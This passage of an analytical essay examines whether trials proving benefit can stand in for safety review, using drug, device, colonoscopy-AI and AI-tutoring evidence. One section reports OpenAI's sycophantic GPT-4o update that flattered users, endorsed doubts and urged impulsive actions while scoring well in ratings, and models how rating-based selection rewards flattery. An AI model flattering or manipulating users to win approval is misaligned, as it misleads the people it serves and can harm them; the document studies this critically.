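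Defenders of substitution have a harder time explaining long-acting olanzapine, the one product that failed on safety alone. It is an injection for patients with schizophrenia who struggle to take daily pills. Trials confirmed that it reduced their symptoms, but early in those trials two episodes of profound sedation occurred within an hour of an injection. Investigators reviewed all the adverse events and found more cases. The eventual rate was 0.07% of injections, or about 1.2% of patients. The FDA approved the drug on condition that health professionals observe every patient for three hours after each injection.

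The effectiveness trials revealed the danger, but the drug still easily passed the test of benefit. A payer looking only at whether symptoms improved would have had no reason to require three hours of observation. Patients got that protection because a regulator reviewed the safety data and could attach conditions to its approval.

The 22 cases can't show how often phase 3 trials detect harm, because the FDA chose them from a larger pool to illustrate what such trials contribute, at a time of growing interest in approving products without them. The trials also weren't purely tests of benefit, since companies design phase 3 trials partly to establish whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks. A weaker benefit requirement might have revealed much less harm. For example, torcetrapib would have met a requirement to show only that it improved cholesterol levels.

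### Devices in Europe and the United States

Another of the 22 products, the CoStar stent, had already gone on sale in Europe. A stent is a mesh tube that props open a narrowed heart artery, and the CoStar also released a drug to stop the artery narrowing again. European approval rested on a small study suggesting that it performed as well as its rivals. The FDA insisted on a larger trial. Among 1,700 American patients, 11% of those with a CoStar had a heart attack, a re-narrowed artery or a cardiac death within eight months, compared with 6.9% of those with an established stent.

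Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, explain that the strictest American route for medical devices, premarket approval, required clinical data on safety and effectiveness. In the European Union (EU), private certification bodies could approve the same device on more limited evidence that it worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. A stent might hold an artery open as intended, for example, without anyone having shown that patients had fewer heart attacks. The EU has since tightened its rules.

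Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, used this difference to compare later safety problems. They identified 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. They found alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjustment for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices, though the size of the difference is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

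Of the 232 EU-first devices, 103 had no US approval. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) found a similar pattern in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*. Of 27 newly approved European devices, only seven also had American approval, with a delay of three to seven years between the two approvals. Kramer and colleagues describe an analysis of seven devices that the FDA rejected for reasons including flawed study designs and missing clinical data. Five of the seven had European approval.

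These comparisons don't isolate the effect of requiring proof of effectiveness. The FDA reviewed safety too, so the lower rate of alerts can't be attributed entirely to proof of benefit. Companies may also have taken their least proven devices to Europe first because approval there was easier. Many of the American approvals did not require new proof of effectiveness. TCTMD, a news site for heart specialists, reports that only 21% of the devices approved in both places went through full premarket approval in the United States. Another 37% were supplements to earlier approvals, and 40% went through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

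A comparison of the American routes seems to show the opposite. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) tracked recalls through the end of 2019 for every device that received premarket approval or 510(k) clearance between 2008 and 2017, excluding supplements. Companies recalled 84 of the 310 devices with premarket approval (27%) and 3,012 of the 28,246 with 510(k) clearance (11%). After accounting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval, the stricter route, were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time, and 7.3 times as likely to face the most serious class of recall.

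Devices that must prove effectiveness can have a higher recall rate even if the requirement makes them safer. The FDA reserves premarket approval, the stricter route, mainly for high-risk products such as implantable pacemakers, while powered wheelchairs and similar products usually go through 510(k) clearance. Suppose that premarket approval halves the risk of recall for any device. If pacemakers would otherwise have had a 54% risk, approval lowers it to 27%, which is still far above the 11% risk for wheelchairs that never went through it. A direct comparison of recall rates is therefore confounded, because a device's riskiness affects both the route it takes and its chance of recall.

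Regulators watch high-risk devices more closely after approval, which probably uncovers more faults. Recalls are also only a rough measure of harm. Dubin and colleagues point out that Bayer withdrew Essure, a sterilisation implant that had raised major safety concerns, without a formal recall. They add that one metal hip implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler, although the FDA put the stapler's recall in a more serious class. Several earlier studies found more recalls among 510(k) devices, but most did not adjust for the larger number of those devices.

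The study by Hwang and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because it compared high-profile devices from the same three specialties, though the EU-first devices may still have been riskier. A fairer test would compare injuries from devices of similar risk, some approved with proof of effectiveness and some without. Researchers have had little chance to attempt this in Europe. When Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues (2025) gathered 139 studies for their *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, they found only nine that examined approval in the EU and blamed restricted access to the data.

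## Harms that the chosen outcome does not measure

The substitution argument depends on serious harms worsening the outcome a study measures. That held for torcetrapib because the investigators counted heart attacks and deaths. When a study measures something narrower, a product can do serious harm while the measured result stays the same or even improves.

### Heart drugs that suppressed extra beats

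In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely than others to die suddenly. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. It seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives too, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

The investigators began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. According to the software company Veeva's record of the trial, patients first took a drug openly so that the investigators could see who responded. Only responders entered the main trial, a randomised comparison with a placebo, so everyone in it had already shown the benefit that doctors were prescribing the drugs for.

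In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The moricizine part of the trial continued until August 1991, when it also ended because of excess deaths.

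More evidence of the same benefit would never have revealed this. Write s for the number of extra beats a drug removes, k for the change in the risk of death that comes from removing one of them, and d for everything else the drug does to that risk. The drug's whole effect on the risk of death is then

E = ks + d.

A bigger study of heartbeats gives a more precise estimate of s, but no information about d, because nobody is comparing deaths. It also doesn't test k, which doctors had guessed from the fact that patients with fewer extra beats tended to live longer. With a million patients, the makers could have known s almost exactly and still not known whether the drugs prevented deaths or caused them, because patients who died would just have stopped supplying recordings.

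Records of other side effects might not have helped much to reveal the harm. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about as common on placebo as on the drugs, and the investigators did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths. They found the harm because they had chosen sudden cardiac death as the main outcome and also counted deaths from any cause.

The result applies to a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent reappraisal, accepts the warning against flecainide for people with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart, but argues that doctors extended the finding to other heart conditions without direct evidence. The d in the equation may be large for one group and small for another, and counting extra beats can't distinguish the two groups.

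### Better practice and worse exams

A school that buys an AI tutor wants its pupils to learn, but it is easiest to measure how well they do while using the tutor. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured both in an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025).

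About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and they then sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for practice. Some classes had only books and notes. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a version with safeguards, which had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full answer.

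Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils who had only books, but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the safeguarded version scored 127% higher in practice than those with only books and about the same in the exam. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, adds that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and that those with the safeguarded version wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Surveying the pupils would therefore not have revealed the problem either.

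The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but its mistakes don't seem to have taught pupils bad mathematics. When its reasoning on a practice problem was often wrong, pupils did worse on that problem but no worse than usual on the matching exam question. Bastani and colleagues conclude that most pupils were copying answers without learning much from them.

A school that chose between the two chatbots on practice scores would have picked the safeguarded one, which is a point in favour of relying on benefit. But practice scores would probably not distinguish the two if they used current models, which rarely get school mathematics wrong. The researchers' problem-by-problem analysis implies that where the ordinary chatbot made no errors, it raised practice scores by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.34 for the safeguarded version.

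*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reproduces the main result from the original data and points out that the exam came only minutes after practice. The exam therefore shows little about what pupils remembered a month later. Later experiments have given mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 adults. In the better-controlled of their two experiments on fractions, some participants had an assistant that already held the correct solutions, then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had the assistant. The loss was concentrated among those who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the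 assistant, so the difference between these two groups may partly reflect differences between the people in them.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which a random half of 153 students got AI help early. Their homework scores rose. On a midterm without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower than the others after adjustment for an earlier exam, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 higher).

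The best evidence on the other side comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. That group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and was still 3.9 points ahead a week later. Most of the AI users had asked for explanations. The few who had AI do the work for them also handed in better essays, but their advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without AI a week later.

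AI tutoring can evidently help people learn, though how much seems to depend heavily on the tool's design and how people use it. But in all these experiments, people's work improved while they had AI help, whether their later performance without it rose, fell or stayed the same. A school district therefore can't tell from assisted scores alone how a tool affects what students can do without it.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

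In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen raise the rate in randomised trials, and a payer could reasonably accept that as proof of benefit.

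Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021, for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

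With AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%. That was 2.9 points higher than on days without AI in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI was introduced, though after adjustment the second difference could be due to chance. If AI had made doctors worse at working alone, that harm would have made AI look more beneficial by lowering the comparison group's results. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit found in earlier randomised trials.

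The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. After Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The later patients differed from the earlier ones in age and sex, and unrecorded differences may have mattered too. The largest falls were at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to come down on their own. The researchers later called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters, which appears alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

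Two other studies found no such decline. One, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), compared 4,712 matched patients at one Japanese centre over three years, during which half the rooms had AI. Detection did not decline in the rooms without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

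*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, essentially no change. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which after adjustment did not differ significantly from the rate before AI.

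The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. A hospital that uses AI in only some rooms would therefore have more reason to worry about the loss seen in Poland. Lasting loss of skill seems possible, but there is little evidence for it so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study.

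### Users liked the GPT-4o update

With ChatGPT, the harmful behaviour itself probably raised the product's score. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the chatbot's users at 500 million a week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

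OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Before a release, it runs an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and analysts compare ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The users appeared to like the update, and automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and the company had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back the update despite the good test results. It released the update, and later described that as "the wrong call".

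Many people enjoy agreement, so they give flattering answers a thumbs-up. In OpenAI's test, collecting more of these ratings would only have made the company more confident that its update was an improvement. The makers of the heart drug encainide, by contrast, could have found the deaths by adding mortality as a second outcome in the same study.

OpenAI's safety tests did not catch the problem either. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A safety requirement limited to a fixed list of hazards would have had the same gap.

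This is the company's own account. The company gives no figures from the A/B test, calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and does not estimate how many people the update hurt. The account is still fairly credible on the main point, since a company has little to gain from reporting that it overrode its own experts.

### Why rewarding a measure makes this worse

A product can by chance damage something nobody was measuring, but such damage becomes more likely when a buyer pays according to a measure or a developer selects products by it. A developer can raise a score by doing more of what the score is supposed to represent or by doing something else that also raises it, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

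Suppose a company builds many versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that users rate highest. Call the real help a version gives G and its flattery F, and suppose that each raises ratings equally but that flattery does harm. The rating is R = G + F and the true value is V = G − F. If G and F vary independently between versions, and follow the usual bell curve, then each extra point of rating changes the expected true value by

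(σ²_G − σ²_F) / (σ²_G + σ²_F),

where σ²_G and σ²_F are the variances, which measure how much the versions differ in help and in flattery. If help has four times the variance of flattery, an extra point of rating brings 0.6 of a point of true value. If the two variances are equal, it brings nothing on average. If flattery has four times the variance of help, choosing the better-rated version costs 0.6 of a point.

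This suggests that a measure can work well for years and then fail. Early versions of a product differ a lot in how much they help, so the ratings are informative. Once developers have made the obvious improvements, later versions may differ mainly in how pleasant they are, and choosing between them by ratings starts to do harm. The numbers are invented, but the relation holds for any score that rewards both something good and something bad.

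Training does this kind of selection over and over. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI describes, the developer has the model write responses, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated ones more likely. In the April update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the ratings. It thinks the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the result in an A/B test, partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down. A buyer who demanded user satisfaction as proof of benefit would have relied on the same kind of evidence that had probably helped cause the sycophancy.

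The adenoma detection rate may be losing its value as a predictor of cancer in a similar way. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter, argues that the rate predicts cancer probably because careful doctors inspect the whole bowel and so find more growths of every kind. AI mostly helps doctors notice very small adenomas already in view, so it can raise the rate without making anyone more careful. The letter warns that this leaves the rate open to gaming. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 participants in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, but the detection of advanced growths only from 11.5% to 12.7%. With these gains, a hospital paid according to its adenoma detection rate would look 22% better, even though its detection of the more dangerous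 growths improved by only about 10%.

The letter also suggests that AI distracts doctors from serious lesions. In Okumura's data, doctors without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often. But that study was observational, and in the meta-analysis, detection of advanced growths was slightly higher with AI. The evidence for a gap between the measure and its purpose is stronger than the evidence for actual harm.

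Payers face the same difficulty with any target, including the blood pressure and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) targets in Medicare's ACCESS model. Lower blood pressure is usually good for people, so a company that meets the target will often have helped its patients. But if nobody is counting falls, the company also has a reason to lower blood pressure in a frail patient who then feels faint and falls. The difficulty can also arise without anyone gaming a target, as when an American algorithm used patients' healthcare costs to represent how ill they were.

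### What a broader outcome can fix

Defenders of substitution can reply, with good reason, that these harms call for choosing better outcomes to measure, not for a separate safety requirement. Counting deaths revealed the harm from the heart drugs, and an exam revealed the loss of learning. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit doctors' performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule periods of work with the AI off. OpenAI has said it will test for sycophancy before release. If payers required measures of deaths from any cause, how well patients function overall, and how well people perform without the tool, the first premise would hold much more often than it does now.

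A count of deaths from any cause includes fatal harms that nobody foresaw, but most AI products have no equivalent measure. A company could survey chatbot users about their wellbeing a year later, but this and other broader measures would cover only the harms that their designers included. A survey about loneliness, for example, would not record the savings that a user lost on a business plan the chatbot had praised.

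Researchers also have to think of the right outcome before the study begins. A meta-analysis had already pooled 20 randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy when the Polish researchers searched for original research on whether it weakened doctors' unaided skills. They found none, although a European professional society had warned of the risk in 2019. Measuring any loss of skill requires a comparison group that has never used the tool, or a record of performance from before it arrived. A hospital where every doctor already works with AI may have neither.

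Even with complete measurements, people can disagree about what counts as harm. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who practise one skill less may put their attention to better use elsewhere, much as people did with calculators, and that this becomes unsafe only if they can no longer cope when the AI is missing or misleading. On that view, a fall in unaided detection might be an acceptable trade-off. A loss of unaided skill is harder to accept for the Turkish pupils, because a pupil who can't do the mathematics can't tell which half of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Buyers have to decide how much weight to give unaided performance, and sellers will usually prefer that they give it none.

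Sellers often have a say in which outcome is measured. An AI company bidding for a contract can suggest the outcome on which its product does best, much as an American drug company drafts its own label. It has no reason to suggest one that would reveal a harm the buyer hasn't thought of. A safety requirement can oblige someone to search more widely for harms and give them the authority to act on what they find. OpenAI's expert testers came closest to noticing the problem with GPT-4o, by using the model and forming an impression of it. The company has since committed to blocking releases on such evidence even when the A/B tests look good.

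## Rare and delayed harms: what the size of a study can show

A study that records every kind of injury can still miss a harm if too few people take part or it ends too soon. The substitution argument's second premise is that the study is large and long enough to show serious harms. But a company that has to prove benefit normally enrols only enough people to show the benefit, and serious harms are usually much rarer than benefits.

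### How many people a study needs

Take a company that wants to show that its app raises the share of users with controlled blood pressure from 50% to 60%. It randomly assigns equal numbers of people to the app and to ordinary care. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of people it needs in each group, or arm, is about

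n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For this improvement, n is about 385.

Suppose the app also doubles the risk of a serious injury from a fall, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Showing that takes about 23,500 people per arm, or 61 times as many. If 10 in 1,000 people already had such injuries, showing the same extra risk of 1 in 1,000 would take about 163,000 people per arm, because the extra cases would be harder to distinguish from those that would have happened anyway.

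Doctors can recognise a harm more easily if it almost never happens otherwise, as with the sedation after olanzapine injections. But somebody in the study still has to suffer the harm. If n people use a product and nobody does, the true risk p could still be as high as the value at which such a run of luck has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, finding no injuries among 385 users is compatible with a true risk of up to about 0.8%, or roughly 7,800 people in a million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers, therefore advises anyone who reads that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

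A risk well below that ceiling can make a product harmful overall. Say the app gives each user 0.02 of a QALY, about a week of full health, but carries an unmeasured 1-in-1,000 risk of an injury that takes away 25 QALYs. A million users would then gain 20,000 QALYs and lose 25,000, an average net loss of 0.005 of a QALY each. Yet an arm of 385 people has about a 68% chance of having no such injuries (0.999³⁸⁵) and a 26% chance of having exactly one, which the investigators could easily attribute to chance.

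The app's expected benefit equals its expected harm when the risk of injury is 1 in 1,250, which is the gain per user (0.02 QALYs) divided by the loss per injury (25 QALYs). By the rule of three, ruling out a higher risk would take about 3,750 users without an injury, nearly ten times as many as the trial needed to show benefit. In general, the number of users required is 3L/G, where L is the loss to each person harmed and G is the gain to each user. If a treatment gave every patient a whole QALY and the loss per injury were the same, 75 patients would be enough.

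A trial of benefit may therefore be a reasonable screen for a product that helps each user a great deal, such as a very effective cancer drug, but it is a poor screen for one that helps a huge number of people slightly, as many AI tools do. Even 3L/G is optimistic, because it assumes somebody would notice the injury and connect it with the product.

A safety regulator that sees only the 385-person study will miss the same harms as the payer. It can ask for a larger study or other kinds of evidence, but that may not be enough either, as with the painkiller rofecoxib.

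### Rofecoxib's stomach benefit and heart risk

The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. The drug was attractive because it seemed gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory painkillers. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials before approval without any sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

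Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial, which Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. The investigators randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to naproxen, an older drug, and followed them for a median of nine months. The two drugs relieved arthritis equally well, but 56 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event, compared with 121 on naproxen. Serious complications occurred in 16 patients on rofecoxib and 37 on naproxen. This was good evidence of a benefit that patients would care about, not just a change in a surrogate outcome.

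The same paper reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, and described the difference as a lower rate on naproxen. Overall death rates were similar, so counting deaths from any cause, which had exposed the danger of encainide and flecainide, would not have revealed this problem. Bombardier and colleagues had known that the older drugs might protect against clots in a way that rofecoxib would not. Independent committees assessed heart and circulatory events, but the trial's design did not include a separate analysis of them.

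The published paper also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib, according to *Expression of Concern* by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). The full count was 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a fivefold difference (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20). A memorandum obtained by subpoena indicated that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three cases four and a half months before publication.

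Compared with the naproxen group, 21 fewer patients on rofecoxib had a serious stomach complication and 16 more had a heart attack. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how bad each event is, but the trial's main outcome did not count heart attacks.

The trial had found the harm, but it had no placebo group because, as Kweder explained, patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have had to go without pain relief. The difference in heart attacks could therefore have been due to rofecoxib causing them or naproxen preventing them. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, a later reconstruction, calls it surprising that people accepted the naproxen explanation.

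The FDA received the results in June 2000, but rofecoxib's label carried no warning about them until April 2002. In the meantime, doctors kept prescribing the drug, and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended it for some patients. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with placebo. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that by then more than 80 million people had taken it and annual sales had passed $2.5 billion.

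*Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates that the drug caused about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks in the United States. Another estimate in circulation, 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide, is probably much too high. It applies the extra risk in the placebo trial to all 80 million users, but many of them took the drug only when they were in pain.

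### Harms missing from published papers

Published papers often leave out harms that investigators recorded. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 comparisons of published and unpublished evidence, mostly about drugs. In comparisons that matched the two versions of the same trials, a median of 46% of the published papers gave information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished documents. Someone relying on the papers alone would have missed a median of 64% of the adverse events, with a range of 43% to 100%.

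Adding the unpublished data usually made estimates of risk more precise without changing the conclusion. Golder and colleagues warn against being too reassured by this, because they had few examples and harms are often too rare for even the combined data to be conclusive. Their review may also exaggerate the difference between published and unpublished data, because researchers who find a large difference are more likely to publish it.

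Sometimes an entire trial goes unpublished. *Why we need easy access* describes an early trial of a heart-rhythm drug from the same broad class as encainide and flecainide, in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. Nobody published it at the time, and doctors went on prescribing drugs of this class.

Harms are reported more fully when reporting is required. A 2007 American law requires companies to submit many trial results to a public registry. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared registry entries with journal articles for the same 202 trials. The registry entries reported all serious adverse events in each arm for 99% of the trials, while the articles did so for 63%. A payer could insist on seeing the fuller record, but a rule that requires only proof of benefit gives a seller no reason to offer it.

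### What trials of medical AI can rule out

Trials of medical AI tend to be small. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found 73 randomised trials of generative AI for medical purposes, with a median of 100 participants. In a trial of that size, if half the participants used the AI and none of them came to harm, the true risk could still be as high as 6%. All 73 trials together enrolled 24,150 people, about half the number a single trial would need to show that a harm had doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000.

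Only 27 of the 74 reports on these trials fully met a reporting standard under which investigators should describe any analysis of the AI's errors or explain why they did none. The standard covers errors whether or not they injure anyone.

Reviews that looked for harm to patients found similar gaps. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, only two of 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* found that investigators rarely planned to measure harms such as overdiagnosis or false reassurance, and it could not draw a conclusion about safety. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* covered 23 trials, six of which reported adverse events in their main results paper.

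A large and careful study can still leave an effect uncertain, as a trial in Kenya did. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI system that commented on their notes. They enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the result favoured the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

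Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI might have cut the odds of these events by 70% or nearly doubled them. The paper calls the assistance "safe" in its summary, but warns in its discussion that the absence of an observed difference is not evidence of equal safety, and that detecting modest differences in rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

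Agweyu and colleagues also looked for errors, which are more common than injuries and so easier to study. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI advice linked to the system's most urgent alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A buyer would still need to know how often clinicians follow bad advice and how often that harms patients. But the review gives a much better idea of the risk than a handful of deaths and hospital admissions.

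### Harms that appear after the trial ends

Enrolling more people in a study cannot reveal a harm that begins after the study ends. A trial that follows 12,000 people for a month and one that follows 1,000 people for a year both observe 1,000 person-years of use, but only the year-long trial can reveal an injury that takes six months to develop. Reporting events per 100 patient-years, as VIGOR did, can obscure this difference.

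The trial that ended rofecoxib's sales was testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*). The extra heart attacks and strokes became apparent only after 18 months, at half the dose that patients took in VIGOR, so a one-year trial at that dose might have missed them. A defender of substitution could cite this as a trial of benefit that revealed a harm, but by then the FDA was requiring Merck to monitor heart risk in its trials because of what VIGOR had shown.

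The harm may have begun before 18 months. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, examined British patients' records and found a 28% higher risk among people who had taken rofecoxib continuously for three to six months. Because heart attacks accumulate slowly in a single trial, an early harm can look delayed.

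The Kenyan trial followed patients for only two weeks, but one of its results might point to later harm. Clinical officers with AI were somewhat less likely to identify a patient as being at risk of type 2 diabetes (adjusted odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98). This was one of many secondary comparisons, so the difference may well be due to chance. If it is real, the consequences would be heart, eye and kidney disease years later, which a 14-day measure of treatment failure could not detect.

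### Watching products after adoption

Defenders of substitution can reply that buyers don't have to settle everything in advance. If the blood pressure app is harmless, a million people who go without it lose a total of 20,000 QALYs, so it might be better to adopt the app and monitor for harm. If it does carry the 1-in-1,000 risk, a million users will suffer about 1,000 injuries, which is easily enough to detect if somebody is counting them.

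There is some evidence that medical records can reveal a drug's harms early. Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked how soon researchers could have detected rofecoxib's harm from British general practice records. One of their methods took people who had had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and compared their use of the drug in the preceding three months with their own use in earlier periods. It gave a clear signal within two years of the drug's launch. A more conventional comparison with other rofecoxib users took three years. The drug stayed on sale for more than five years.

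That result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A system that screened every drug for every illness would raise many false alarms. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use of a drug inflates the estimate from their faster method, and use of a new drug is often rising.

Surveillance also depends on knowing how many people used the product. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports of problems with medical devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm. Calculating an injury rate would require knowing how often doctors used the devices, and the paper finds no single estimate of AI-related harm in healthcare that has such a denominator. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices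 and found recalls more likely where information from clinical studies was missing. Their denominator is the number of devices, however, which does not show how many patients each one affected.

Investigators also need a comparison group, especially for common illnesses. A doctor whose 74-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions, and note that voluntary reports are particularly bad at revealing harms such as heart attacks. Health records can supply a comparison group, but people who take a drug may differ from those who don't in smoking, blood pressure and much else. Kweder told the Senate that some studies using health records had found a heart risk from rofecoxib and others had not, and that the makers of rofecoxib and its main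 rival had sponsored many of these studies.

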